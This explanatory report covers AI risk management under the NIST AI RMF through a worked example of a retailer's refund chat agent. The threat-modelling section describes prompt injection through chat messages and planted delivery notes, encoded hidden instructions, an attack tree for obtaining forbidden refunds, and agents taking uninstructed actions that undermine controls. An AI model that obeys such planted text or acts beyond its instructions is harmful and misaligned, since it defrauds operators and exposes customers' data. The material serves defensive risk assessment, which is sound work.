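# Combining qualitative and quantitative AI risk assessment with threat modelling and scenario testing under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

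## What the NIST framework asks for and which methods it leaves open

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards, published version 1.0 in January 2023. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST gathered public input through a formal request for information, three workshops, and comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is about forty pages long and covers any AI system in any industry.

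The framework's main readers are the people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or use AI systems. They include a laboratory that trains a large model and a bank that buys access to the model and builds a customer service tool on it. NIST expects both to manage risk but notes that they may see it differently, since the developer often does not know how the customer will use the model. Trade associations, researchers, advocacy groups and people whom a system may affect are a further audience, who supply context and norms to the main readers.

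NIST intended the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", so it consists largely of results that an organisation should be able to show, rather than procedures to follow. Probably the most demanding result is that residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place, must not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it has decided in advance to accept. Showing this requires working out how much risk remains and deciding how much is acceptable. NIST specifies neither amount and sets no method for determining them. Threat modelling, qualitative and quantitative assessment, and scenario testing are ways to do so.

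### The four functions

NIST first describes the goal of its tasks, a trustworthy AI system that is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. These qualities can conflict (a more accurate model may be harder to explain), and NIST lets the organisation decide how to balance them.

The tasks are in the framework's Core, which has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a numbered outcome, such as Map 5.1.

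Govern covers the organisation, including its policies, training and lines of responsibility. Under Govern 2.3, for instance, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. A company could meet this by requiring a named executive to approve the release of each system, so that the decision isn't left to the engineer finishing the build.

In Map, a team works out what the system is for, who will come into contact with it and what could go wrong. Under Map 5.1, it records how likely and how large each impact would be, good or bad. NIST suggests drawing evidence from expected use, earlier uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. By the end of Map, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the system.

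The Measure function covers testing and analysis, before release and regularly afterwards. One of its outcomes, Measure 2.6, includes comparing residual risk with risk tolerance and demonstrating that the system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. For example, a medical chatbot fails safely if it passes an unfamiliar question to a nurse instead of guessing.

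Under the Manage function, the organisation acts on the findings by ranking the risks, deciding whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and preparing for incidents. To meet Manage 2.4, it needs a working way to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use, and people who know that doing so is their job.

NIST warns against reading the Core as a checklist. It expects most organisations to start with Govern, then Map, and then move between Measure and Manage, returning to earlier work as the system and its surroundings change. An organisation short of staff may use only some of the categories. NIST also keeps an online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, which suggests actions and, like the framework, is voluntary. The framework also describes "profiles", which are versions of it fitted to one use or industry, such as hiring. An organisation can write one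 profile of how it manages AI risk today and another of how it wants to, then compare them to see what work it needs to do.

### Risk, measurement and tolerance in version 1.0

NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. It does not give a formula for the composite. Many analysts multiply probability by loss, which yields the average loss to expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of costing $1 million, while another costs $1,000 every year without fail. The products are equal:

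0.001 × $1,000,000 = 1 × $1,000 = $1,000 a year.

A small firm could absorb the annual $1,000 loss but go bankrupt from the million-dollar one, so multiplying probability by magnitude hides the difference that matters most to the firm. NIST's definition allows this multiplication but doesn't require an organisation to stop there.

The framework is similarly loose in defining residual risk. Its chapter on risk uses the ordinary definition, the risk remaining after treatment, but Manage 1.4 defines residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The ordinary definition is easier to work with because it plainly includes a risk that a control has reduced but not removed, and it doesn't assume that risks can be added together.

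NIST calls for "quantitative, qualitative, or mixed-method tools" to analyse AI risk. It ranks none of them above the others, and it allows that organisations may need new kinds of measurement, in words or in numbers. A team could therefore follow the text while rating every risk in words. Whether such ratings can show that residual risk is within tolerance depends on how the organisation stated the tolerance. If the limit is a sum of money per year, a rating of "moderate" does not show whether the risk is below it.

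NIST reported in 2023 that there was no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and it warned that people can game or oversimplify metrics. A supplier may not disclose how it assessed its own model. A system that replaces human work needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to construct when the system does the job differently from a person. NIST also notes that AI is harder to test than ordinary software in several ways. Developers have trouble predicting how large pre-trained models will fail, and deciding what to test can be difficult. Laboratory results may also differ from results in real use, so a measured error rate applies to the deployed system only to the extent that the test resembled deployment.

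Under Measure 1.1, a team selects ways to measure the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. The documentation is easy to skip, but if a list contains only quantified risks, its readers will tend to assume the missing ones are zero. NIST states that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. Under Measure 3.2, the organisation also considers how to track risks for which no metric yet exists.

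The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST describes as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST expects tolerance to vary with the application, the law, industry norms and the organisation's resources. Organisations should follow any limit that a regulator or profession has already set. If there is none, they should define a reasonable one and, under Map 1.5, document it. NIST comes closest to setting a limit itself in a passage on unacceptable risk. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risk is present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk, though NIST does not define "catastrophic".

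NIST had good reasons to leave this much open. No single risk tolerance could suit both a film recommender and a system that controls a power station, and NIST wanted the framework to still apply as the technology changed. But two companies can follow it in good faith, choose different methods and tolerances, and reach opposite decisions about the same system, with no way to tell from the framework which was right. Nor did NIST present evidence in 2023 that following the framework makes systems safer. It left that evaluation to future work and encouraged users to check periodically whether their own risk management had improved. An outsider therefore learns little from a company's claim to follow the AI RMF unless the company also states its methods and tolerances.

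### The methods that fill the gap

Threat modelling means writing a structured account, called a threat model, of what could go wrong with a system, who or what would cause it, and by what route. The practice comes from computer security, where the cause is usually an attacker. In November 2026, NIST (2026) issued a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, which are AI systems that can take actions as well as produce text. The taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model needs these details too, along with routes that involve no attacker, such as a system misreading an honest request. A risk scenario is a route written out from cause to consequence so that a team can rate, estimate and test it.

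Qualitative assessment means judging risk in words or ordered levels, such as low, moderate and high. Quantitative assessment means estimating risk as probabilities, frequencies and amounts of harm. A scenario test puts the system, or the people who run it, into a written risk scenario and records what happens. Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail, can supply the adversary for such a test.

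A guardrail is any control that prevents or limits harmful behaviour by an AI system, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a person who approves each action. A cap is a guardrail that sets a numerical upper limit, for example on payment size, number of actions or running time.

A threat model describes how harm might occur, but not how often it will or how much damage it would do. Ratings such as "high" or "low" let a team sort a long list of risks quickly and include evidence that can't be quantified, but two people may mean different things by "high". Numerical estimates can show whether a total exceeds a limit, but they cover only the scenarios on the list, and a precise figure may rest on a guess. A scenario test shows what the system did under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions arise. Guardrails and caps reduce risk without measuring it, so an organisation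 that has only these cannot tell whether they are tight enough.

Much of the benefit of combining the methods comes from using one to correct another. The threat model provides the scenarios, and the team uses quick ratings to choose which ones need a numerical estimate. The estimate usually depends on one or two quantities that nobody knows well, such as how often an attack gets past a filter. A test can replace the guess with an observed rate. It may also reveal a route to harm that the threat model missed, which the team then adds.

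Version 1.0 only partly specifies where these steps belong among the four functions, and the terms "threat modelling", "red teaming" and "guardrail" do not appear in it. Where NIST's wording does not specify a step's place, the table follows common practice.

| Step | Function | Nearest outcome in version 1.0 | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the risk tolerance | Map, under policies from Govern | Map 1.5, on determining and documenting tolerances | NIST's wording |
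| Threat modelling | Map | Map 5.1, on the likelihood and size of each impact | Common practice |
| Qualitative and quantitative assessment | Map and Measure | Map 5.1, and Measure 1.1 on choosing methods | NIST's wording |
| Scenario testing | Measure | Measure 2.3, on performance in conditions similar to deployment | Common practice; NIST writes of "simulation and in-domain testing" |
| Comparing residual risk with tolerance | Measure | Measure 2.6 | NIST's wording |
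| Choosing guardrails and caps | Manage | Manage 1.3, on responses to high-priority risks | Common practice; NIST writes of "controls" |

The framework's functions overlap. NIST puts likelihood and magnitude under Map but the tools for analysing risk under Measure, so a team that rates its risks is working in both. A team also identifies its internal controls under Map 4.2, regularly checks whether existing ones work under Measure 1.2, and plans new ones under Manage. NIST has no rule against filing a threat model under Measure. Version 1.0 gives almost no guidance on how to choose a number for a cap. The nearest passage says that people should use judgement in deciding on metrics for trustworthiness and their "precise threshold values".

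### Revisions and a change of name

NIST planned to update the framework and promised a formal review no later than 2028. Before that review, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice at the top of the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In version 1.0, this most clearly affects the third category of Govern, on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing models, may also be affected. None of these subjects relates to the definition of risk, the choice of measurement tools or the decision not to set a risk tolerance.

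In April 2026 NIST also began work on a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. The concept note for it, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), comes closer to the language of guardrails and testing than NIST did in 2023. Its examples of more trustworthy systems include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously and have "tested, evaluated, validated, and verified guardrails". Sheh and Stanley stress rigorous testing and robustness against adversaries throughout a system's life, as well as the sector's need for systems that behave deterministically and fail safely. The note is a plan and a request for input, so it contains no test procedures or figures for acceptable risk.

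In autumn 2026 US agencies, including NIST, began to write "super intelligence" (SI) for what they had called artificial intelligence. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that an internal cable had extended President Trump's change of term to the State Department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, while preserving legal language and historical records. NIST last modified its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30, 2026.

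The new term can mislead because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a machine that far surpasses people, while the agencies use it much more broadly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, applies "Super Intelligence" to banks' everyday work in credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service in its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). In NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), "SI incidents" include cyberattacks on SI systems as well as harm from their misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

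On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, described it as the successor to AI RMF 1.0, and asked for public comment. The image with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under NIST's 2023 numbering rule, a change in the first digit marks a major revision. Version 1.0 remains the finished edition while the draft is open for comment. An organisation that cites the framework's outcomes by number should record which version it means.

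## Defining the system and deciding how much risk is acceptable

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to run its customer service chat. The agent will handle 200,000 conversations a month and can issue refunds. All figures in this example are illustrative.

Before anyone tests the agent, the retailer needs a written description of it and a limit on the harm it will accept. Testers are unlikely to look for misuse of a tool that the description leaves out, and without a limit no test result can count as a failure. This work falls under the AI RMF's Govern and Map functions.

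### Describing the system

The table matches each part of the description to the nearest outcomes in version 1.0. NIST wrote no outcome specifically about the tools a system can operate, so that row is the loosest fit.

| What the retailer records | For the refund agent | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Answering questions about orders and refunding purchases that meet the refund policy | Map 1.1 (purpose and setting), Map 3.3 (scope) |
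| Users | Customers, and staff who take over difficult conversations | Map 1.1 |
| Other people affected | Customers who never use the chat but whose records are in the same database | Map 1.1, Map 5.1 (impacts) |
| Data | Messages, order histories and payment records | Map 1.6 (requirements such as privacy) |
| Tools and permissions | Looking up orders and issuing refunds | Map 3.3, Map 3.5 (human oversight) |
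| Suppliers | The company that provides the underlying model | Govern 6.1 and Map 4.1 (third-party risks) |
| Authority | The executive who approves release, and the staff who can stop the agent | Govern 2.1 (roles), Govern 2.3 (executive responsibility) |

Permissions deserve the most care because they limit the damage a deceived agent can do. If the agent can search every customer's payment records, a fraudster who fools it may obtain any of them. The fraudster would gain much less if the database returned only the logged-in customer's records.

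The description should also cover uses the agent is not meant for. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's summary of new guidance for US bank examiners, lists suggested records that include a system's excluded uses, who or what may invoke it, and when a person must review or suspend it. If the retailer excludes price negotiation, for example, a tester who talks the agent into a discount has found a failure. The description should also cover who or what may invoke the agent, because some customers may send their own AI agents to ask for the refund.

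The system is harder to describe when another company supplies the model. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that a supplier's risk measures may not match those of the company deploying the system. A supplier might report how often its model refuses to help with weapons, but the retailer could hardly use that figure to estimate the risk of false refund claims. The supplier may also replace the model after the retailer has finished testing, so the retailer should record the model's version and revisit the description when it changes.

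The person with authority to stop the project should not have a bonus that depends on its launch. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) goes further and divides the responsibility. A "risk owner" manages a particular risk, the board oversees senior managers' decisions about it, and independent auditors can challenge those decisions.

### Writing a tolerance that someone can check

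A policy of "low tolerance for fraud" is impossible to check, because nobody can say which result would breach it. The retailer instead writes three limits:

- at most $40,000 a year in expected fraud loss;
- at most $200,000 in losses from any one attack campaign;
- no access by the agent to other customers' payment data.

At 200,000 conversations a month the agent handles 2.4 million a year, so the limit on expected loss allows an average of

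$40,000 ÷ 2,400,000 ≈ $0.017,

or about 1.7 cents per conversation. If traffic doubles, the annual limit stays the same and the allowance per conversation halves. A limit per conversation would have let the total grow with the traffic.

The retailer also needs the $200,000 limit because an average can hide a ruinous event. One $200,000 campaign every five years would average $40,000 a year, which is the whole annual allowance. One every ten years would average only $20,000, but the loss in the year of the attack would still be five times the $40,000 limit. A single year's losses therefore don't prove whether expected loss was above or below that limit. The retailer has to estimate its expected annual loss, compare the estimate with the $40,000 limit, and update it as losses come in.

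The campaign limit is easier to check because a single event can break it, but the retailer has to define a campaign. A campaign could be all the fraud that one person or group commits using one method until the retailer blocks it. Without a definition, the fraud team could record a $300,000 loss as two campaigns of $150,000.

Campos and colleagues prefer limits that combine probability and severity over a period of time, as the $40,000 limit does. Where severity is hard to quantify, they suggest describing a harmful event in words and capping its probability. Their example allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The retailer could have treated payment data this way, or put a price on each leak. It chose a ban because, with a price, enough profit from the agent could justify leaks that harmed customers who had no say and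 no share of the profit.

A ban can work as a design rule, so that the agent never receives credentials for other customers' payment records. It also works as a stopping rule, since one confirmed access is a breach regardless of the harm it caused. However, a ban can't guarantee that the banned event will never happen, and no amount of testing could show that it won't. The list of bans should be short. NIST cautions that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the effort uses resources needed to manage other risks.

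### Choosing the scope and the number

A limit also needs a scope. "Fraud loss" leaves out refunds that the agent grants to honest customers by mistake, so the retailer needs a separate limit for those or a wider definition. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses US rules for rocket launches to show how scope affects the number. The rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. If the retailer splits its $40,000 allowance among several types of fraud, the separate limits should likewise add up to no more than that amount.

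Fraudsters fool human staff too, so the retailer could count only the extra fraud that the agent causes. Where AI worsens an existing risk, Koessler and colleagues usually favour counting the increase, provided it is measured as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But the increase depends on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) documents that AI developers choose baselines inconsistently. The retailer avoids this problem by counting all fraud that goes through the agent.

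Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set risk limits by looking at risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Copying seems to be the most common method, which may be why many regulators share a limit of one in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. They agree less about accidents with many deaths. For one that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The retailer has better information. It can look at its current refund fraud and the savings it expects from the agent, and base the campaign limit on what it could lose at once without cutting other spending.

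It can be worth reducing a risk further even after it meets the limit. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the risk must usually be made "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule suits the retailer well enough, although critics find it vague. If the retailer's expected loss is just under $40,000 and a cheap control would halve it, the retailer should buy the control.

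### Setting the limits before the results arrive

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance guards against motivated reasoning. By the time test results arrive, a team may have spent months on the agent and promised its managers a launch date, and a loss slightly above what the company would once have accepted can start to look reasonable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also recommends deciding in advance how to measure the risk and how to choose between options such as releasing a system and holding it back.

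Once the $40,000 limit is fixed, a team has more reason to estimate the expected loss just below it, at $39,000 for example. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or splitting a scenario into steps and giving each step to a different assessor, which makes it harder for any one of them to influence the overall estimate.

The retailer can still change a limit later, and NIST expects tolerances to change over time. The executive who approved the old limit should approve the new one and record the reasons before the next round of results. If the retailer changes a limit after a failed test and the only effect is to turn the failure into a pass, the original limit did not constrain the retailer.

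### Limits on risk and limits on capability

The retailer's two money limits are risk thresholds, which set how much harm is acceptable and, for expected loss, how likely that harm is allowed to be. Developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, more often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. One such threshold might be the ability to give useful help to someone making a biological weapon.

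Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they refer directly to harm. A model with a dangerous ability may cause little harm if few people want to misuse it or if society is well defended. Risk thresholds also express different dangers in common units, such as deaths or dollars. A developer that sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for persuasion may unknowingly accept much more risk from one than from the other. For regulators, a limit on risk also has the advantage of leaving companies free to find better safeguards as the technology changes.

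An advantage of capability thresholds is that developers can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate its risk. Frontier AI has few past incidents, so risk estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. The necessary knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on possible attackers.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both. A developer would first set a risk threshold, then work out which abilities would push risk above it, and make most release decisions by testing for those abilities. Campos and colleagues add safeguards to the calculation. A developer might measure risk by a model's score on hacking tasks, and measure control by how often its safeguards block misuse. For a fixed risk tolerance, a higher hacking score requires a higher blocking rate. The calculation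 depends on an accurate account of how hacking ability leads to harm, which is the part developers know least about.

The retailer can use its risk thresholds more directly because its losses are in dollars and its own refund records show how often people already try to cheat it. Capability tests still help because they measure the share of fraudulent requests the agent grants, which is one input to the loss estimate.

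### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues write about harm to society, not a company's own financial losses. The distinction affects who has the right to set a limit on risk. If the retailer bears the cost of refund fraud, it can reasonably decide how much to accept, but a frontier developer that sets its own threshold is deciding how much danger other people will face.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable and have set the limits too loosely. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered quantitative risk analysis and held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and leave society's decision-makers to judge which are acceptable. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, US limits for nuclear power and other hazardous technologies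 came largely from this kind of deliberation. They say AI companies have bypassed it by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks.

Khlaaf and Myers West also deny that tests of general capability can establish safety. Safety engineers assess a particular system in a particular setting and specify how often its protections may fail. The four "safety integrity levels" the two cite range from a protection that fails 1% to 10% of the times it is needed to one that fails 0.001% to 0.01% of the time. A developer's claim that its model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe contains no comparable figure. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This matters to the retailer because a trick that fools one employee may fail on the next, while a trick that fools the agent may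 work in thousands of conversations before anyone notices.

Khlaaf and Myers West focus mostly on military uses and argue from history and companies' published frameworks. They don't measure how loose the limits are, which would be hard because a threshold that doesn't state a probability can't be compared with a standard like US aviation's, which allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides some evidence about procedure. It gives one developer 0% for its process of defining a risk tolerance, because the assessors found no sign that the developer had consulted the public or regulators, or had considered the norms of other industries. A poor process makes a loose limit more likely but doesn't prove that the limit is loose.

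Koessler and colleagues, like Campos and colleagues, agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set limits on societal risk, but they argue that a company already accepts some risk whenever it releases a model. Until regulators act, an explicit limit at least lets outsiders see how much risk the company has accepted. This is a good reason to publish limits, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf and Myers West's concern that familiar safety terms can make an untested system look as though it meets an established standard. A published limit deserves the trust given to such a standard only if it is specific enough that a system could fail to meet it and someone outside the company can check the result.

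The retailer has less freedom to accept risk with payment data than with its own money, because a leak would harm its customers. It should start from data protection law and the payment card industry's security rules. An outright ban also means it doesn't have to decide for its customers how many leaks are tolerable.

### How risk tiers decide the depth of assessment

A company with dozens of AI systems can't examine them all as closely as it examines a refund agent. Under Govern 1.3, it matches the amount of risk management to its risk tolerance. Many organisations do this by sorting systems into tiers and assessing the higher tiers in more depth.

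US bank supervisors adopted this approach in 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published risk tiers for examiners to use. In November, the OCC published its own framework for examiners, which includes an illustrative tiering method. The framework addressed a gap left in April, when the OCC excluded generative and agentic AI from its revised guidance on model risk because both were new and changing quickly.

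The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by how much agency it gives the system and by how much human oversight there is. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk because, as the OCC points out, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

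Morrison Foerster lists more specific criteria, including reversibility, permissions and the sensitivity of the data. The table applies several of them to the refund agent and to a second invented system, an assistant that drafts replies for the retailer's staff.

| Criterion | Drafting assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | An employee has to correct a bad draft, or sends a wrong answer | The retailer pays a fraudster |
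| Reversibility | Easy to reverse until the employee sends the reply | Hard to reverse once the fraudster has the money |
| Autonomy | An employee approves every reply | The agent acts during the conversation |
| Permissions | Reading orders | Reading orders and issuing refunds |
| Sensitivity of data | Order histories | Order histories and payment records |

The refund agent belongs in a higher tier on every row, even if both systems run on the same model.

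For uses with more serious consequences, the OCC suggests tighter restrictions on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger plans for recovering from failure. Oversight can mean that a person approves each action beforehand, or monitors the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster's summary lists the volume of work as a factor in that choice, and it matters a great deal at 200,000 conversations a month. The summary also covers approval at several stages of a project, and monitoring for rare, costly events as well as average performance.

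On this basis, the retailer could set two levels of work. The drafting assistant might need a one-page description, a risk rating in words and a short test. The refund agent would need a full threat model, numerical estimates of loss, tests in which people try to defraud it, and an executive's approval before each stage of release.

The OCC's framework does not bind banks, let alone retailers. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use it to assess themselves or define a separate risk appetite for AI. An organisation can still document its tolerances under Map 1.5 by making the AI system's limit part of an existing one. The retailer would do well to take the $40,000 out of its overall fraud budget. If each new system added its own allowance, the total could grow beyond what the company can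 afford without anyone approving it.

A tier is provisional because the retailer assigns it before studying how the system might fail. Someone outside the project team should confirm the choice, since the team has a reason to prefer a low tier, which means less work and an earlier launch. The retailer should also check the tier again whenever the system's permissions change. For example, if the retailer later lets the drafting assistant issue refunds, the one-page assessment no longer covers what the assistant can do.

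## Threat modelling: listing how the system could cause harm

The refund agent's threat model should describe at least one believable way an ordinary chat message could lead to a breach of each of the retailer's three limits. Two of the limits are on fraud losses, and the third bans access to other customers' payment data.

A team draws how data moves through the system and marks where it passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. The team lists what it could lose and what might cause the loss, then works out how each cause could lead to each loss. Someone who handles refunds every day should take part, because engineers often don't know how people cheat.

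### Data flows and trust boundaries

Most teams start with a data-flow diagram, which has only four kinds of element, as *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) describes. Processes are running code, data stores are files and databases, and external entities are people or code outside the team's control. Data flows connect the other three. In the retailer's system, one refund involves these flows:

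1. A customer's message reaches the agent's software through the chat page.
2. The software combines the message with the retailer's instructions in a prompt, the text that goes to the supplier's model.
3. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the next prompt.
4. The model outputs a request for a refund, and the software passes the order number and amount to the payment system.
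5. The payment system sends the money and returns a confirmation.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's March 2025 taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues define an agent by a loop in which software repeatedly prompts a model, acts on its output and feeds the result back to the model.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the places where data passes between parts of the system that work under different security rules. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) places these boundaries where security assumptions change between sender and receiver, so marking only the technical connections is not enough. The retailer's payment system relies on the agent having already checked the refund policy, but the agent's output depends partly on text that the customer wrote. A fraudulent refund could therefore go through even if the connection between the two is encrypted and logged.

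Language models receive instructions and data through one channel, whereas ordinary software can keep them apart. Vassilev and colleagues identify this as the weakness behind indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in something the model reads. The retailer's instruction to follow the refund policy and a customer's text telling the agent to ignore it end up in the same prompt. The most important trust boundary is therefore inside the prompt, where no access rule enforces it.

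Untrusted text can also come from the retailer's own database, because customers write the delivery notes attached to their orders. If the diagram marks the whole order database as trusted, the team will probably miss this route. An attacker can make planted text hard to spot, for instance by encoding it and instructing the model to decode it.

### Assets, attackers and accidents

The retailer's assets include its money, its customers' payment data and order histories, and the service itself. A list of only the company's property would leave out the harm to honest customers, who lose money if the agent wrongly refuses them a refund.

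The team lists possible attackers, who may differ in ability and knowledge. An opportunist with one account may copy a trick from a website and try it once. An organised group may have hundreds of accounts and software that runs the chats. A former employee may know the exact wording of the agent's instructions. All three want refunds, but they could do very different amounts of damage before anyone noticed.

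Accidents need the same treatment. The agent may misread an honest request, the payment system may respond late, or the supplier may change the model. An agent may also exceed its task without anyone telling it to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, but the retailer can use the term for a cause that a list of attackers would leave out.

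### Aids for finding routes to harm

Several aids help a team trace the routes to harm more systematically. A team working from memory would mostly find the attacks it had recently read about.

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, is the usual starting point. Its name stands for six classes of threat to software:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else;
- tampering with data or code;
- repudiation, or denying an action that the records can't prove;
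- information disclosure;
- denial of service;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers that the user should not have.

The team goes through the diagram and asks which classes apply to each element. For the refund agent, repudiation would mean a customer denying having asked for a refund. The team therefore asks whether the retailer can show which conversation triggered it, a question few people would think of unprompted.

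The work grows quickly with the diagram. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, studied a small German firm's system for processing customer emails and writing market reports. It had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, or 46 elements. Checking all six classes against each would take

46 × 6 = 276 checks.

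Shorter versions of STRIDE check only the threat classes most likely to affect each type of element or interaction. They save time, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation which found that STRIDE already misses threats.

The six STRIDE classes also don't fit AI systems neatly. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends tampering to include contaminating training data, and treats jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) as elevation of privilege. An older method by Mauri and Damiani has the same name, so a threat model should specify which one the team used. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) splits tampering in two, because an attacker's data can enter where the software builds the prompt or where it runs a tool. The retailer would need different controls in each place.

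An attack tree works backwards from one goal. The goal is at the top, and the branches below it are ways to achieve it. Some branches are alternatives, while others list conditions that must all hold. A small tree for the refund agent might look like this:

- **Goal:** obtain a refund that the policy forbids.
  - *Either* give the agent an instruction in the chat. This requires an account with a past order, *and* wording that the agent follows, *and* a payment that goes out before anyone reviews it.
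  - *Or* put the instruction in a delivery note, then start a chat that leads the agent to read the note. The payment must again go out before a review.
  - *Or* steal an employee's password and approve the refund without using the agent.

The tree shows that the retailer could block the chat route in three places, and only one of them depends on how the model behaves. But a tree covers only the goals that someone thought to put at the top, so a team that draws one for refunds will learn little about payment data.

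Catalogues help a team list attacks it has never seen. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which arranges known attacks on AI by the attacker's aims and techniques. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is first, and the list also includes excessive agency, where a system has more power to act than its task requires. OWASP's separate list for agents includes tool misuse and poisoned memory. *AI Agent Attack Surface Map and Security Checklist*, a blog post (Ganglani, 2026), matches the agent list to eight places where an attacker can reach an agent, which makes the list easier to use alongside a diagram.

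Two studies of the same medical assistant combined these aids. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) starts with a STRIDE analysis of every element and adds attacks from ATLAS, the OWASP list and ordinary computer security. It places the threats at eight security boundaries and uses them to build trees of attacks and defences. The threats fall into three families: conventional attacks such as stolen credentials, technical attacks on the model, and manipulation through conversation. All three are forms of attack, so the method would need to be supplemented to find harmful mistakes made in good faith.

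Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for complex systems such as aircraft, where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram showing which parts of the system control others. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe. The controller might fail to take the action when it is needed, take it when it would cause harm, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or, if the action continues over time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analysts look for reasons the controller might act in these ways.

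An agent that can issue refunds could withhold one that is due or issue one that isn't. If the payment system sends the money but is slow to confirm it, the agent's software may treat the missing confirmation as a failed payment and send the request again. The customer would then receive two refunds, even though the customer did nothing wrong and neither the agent nor the payment system broke down. A team that asks only how someone would attack the system might miss this problem.

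STPA takes time, and it doesn't provide a stock of attack techniques. The table compares the aids.

| Aid | Most useful for finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
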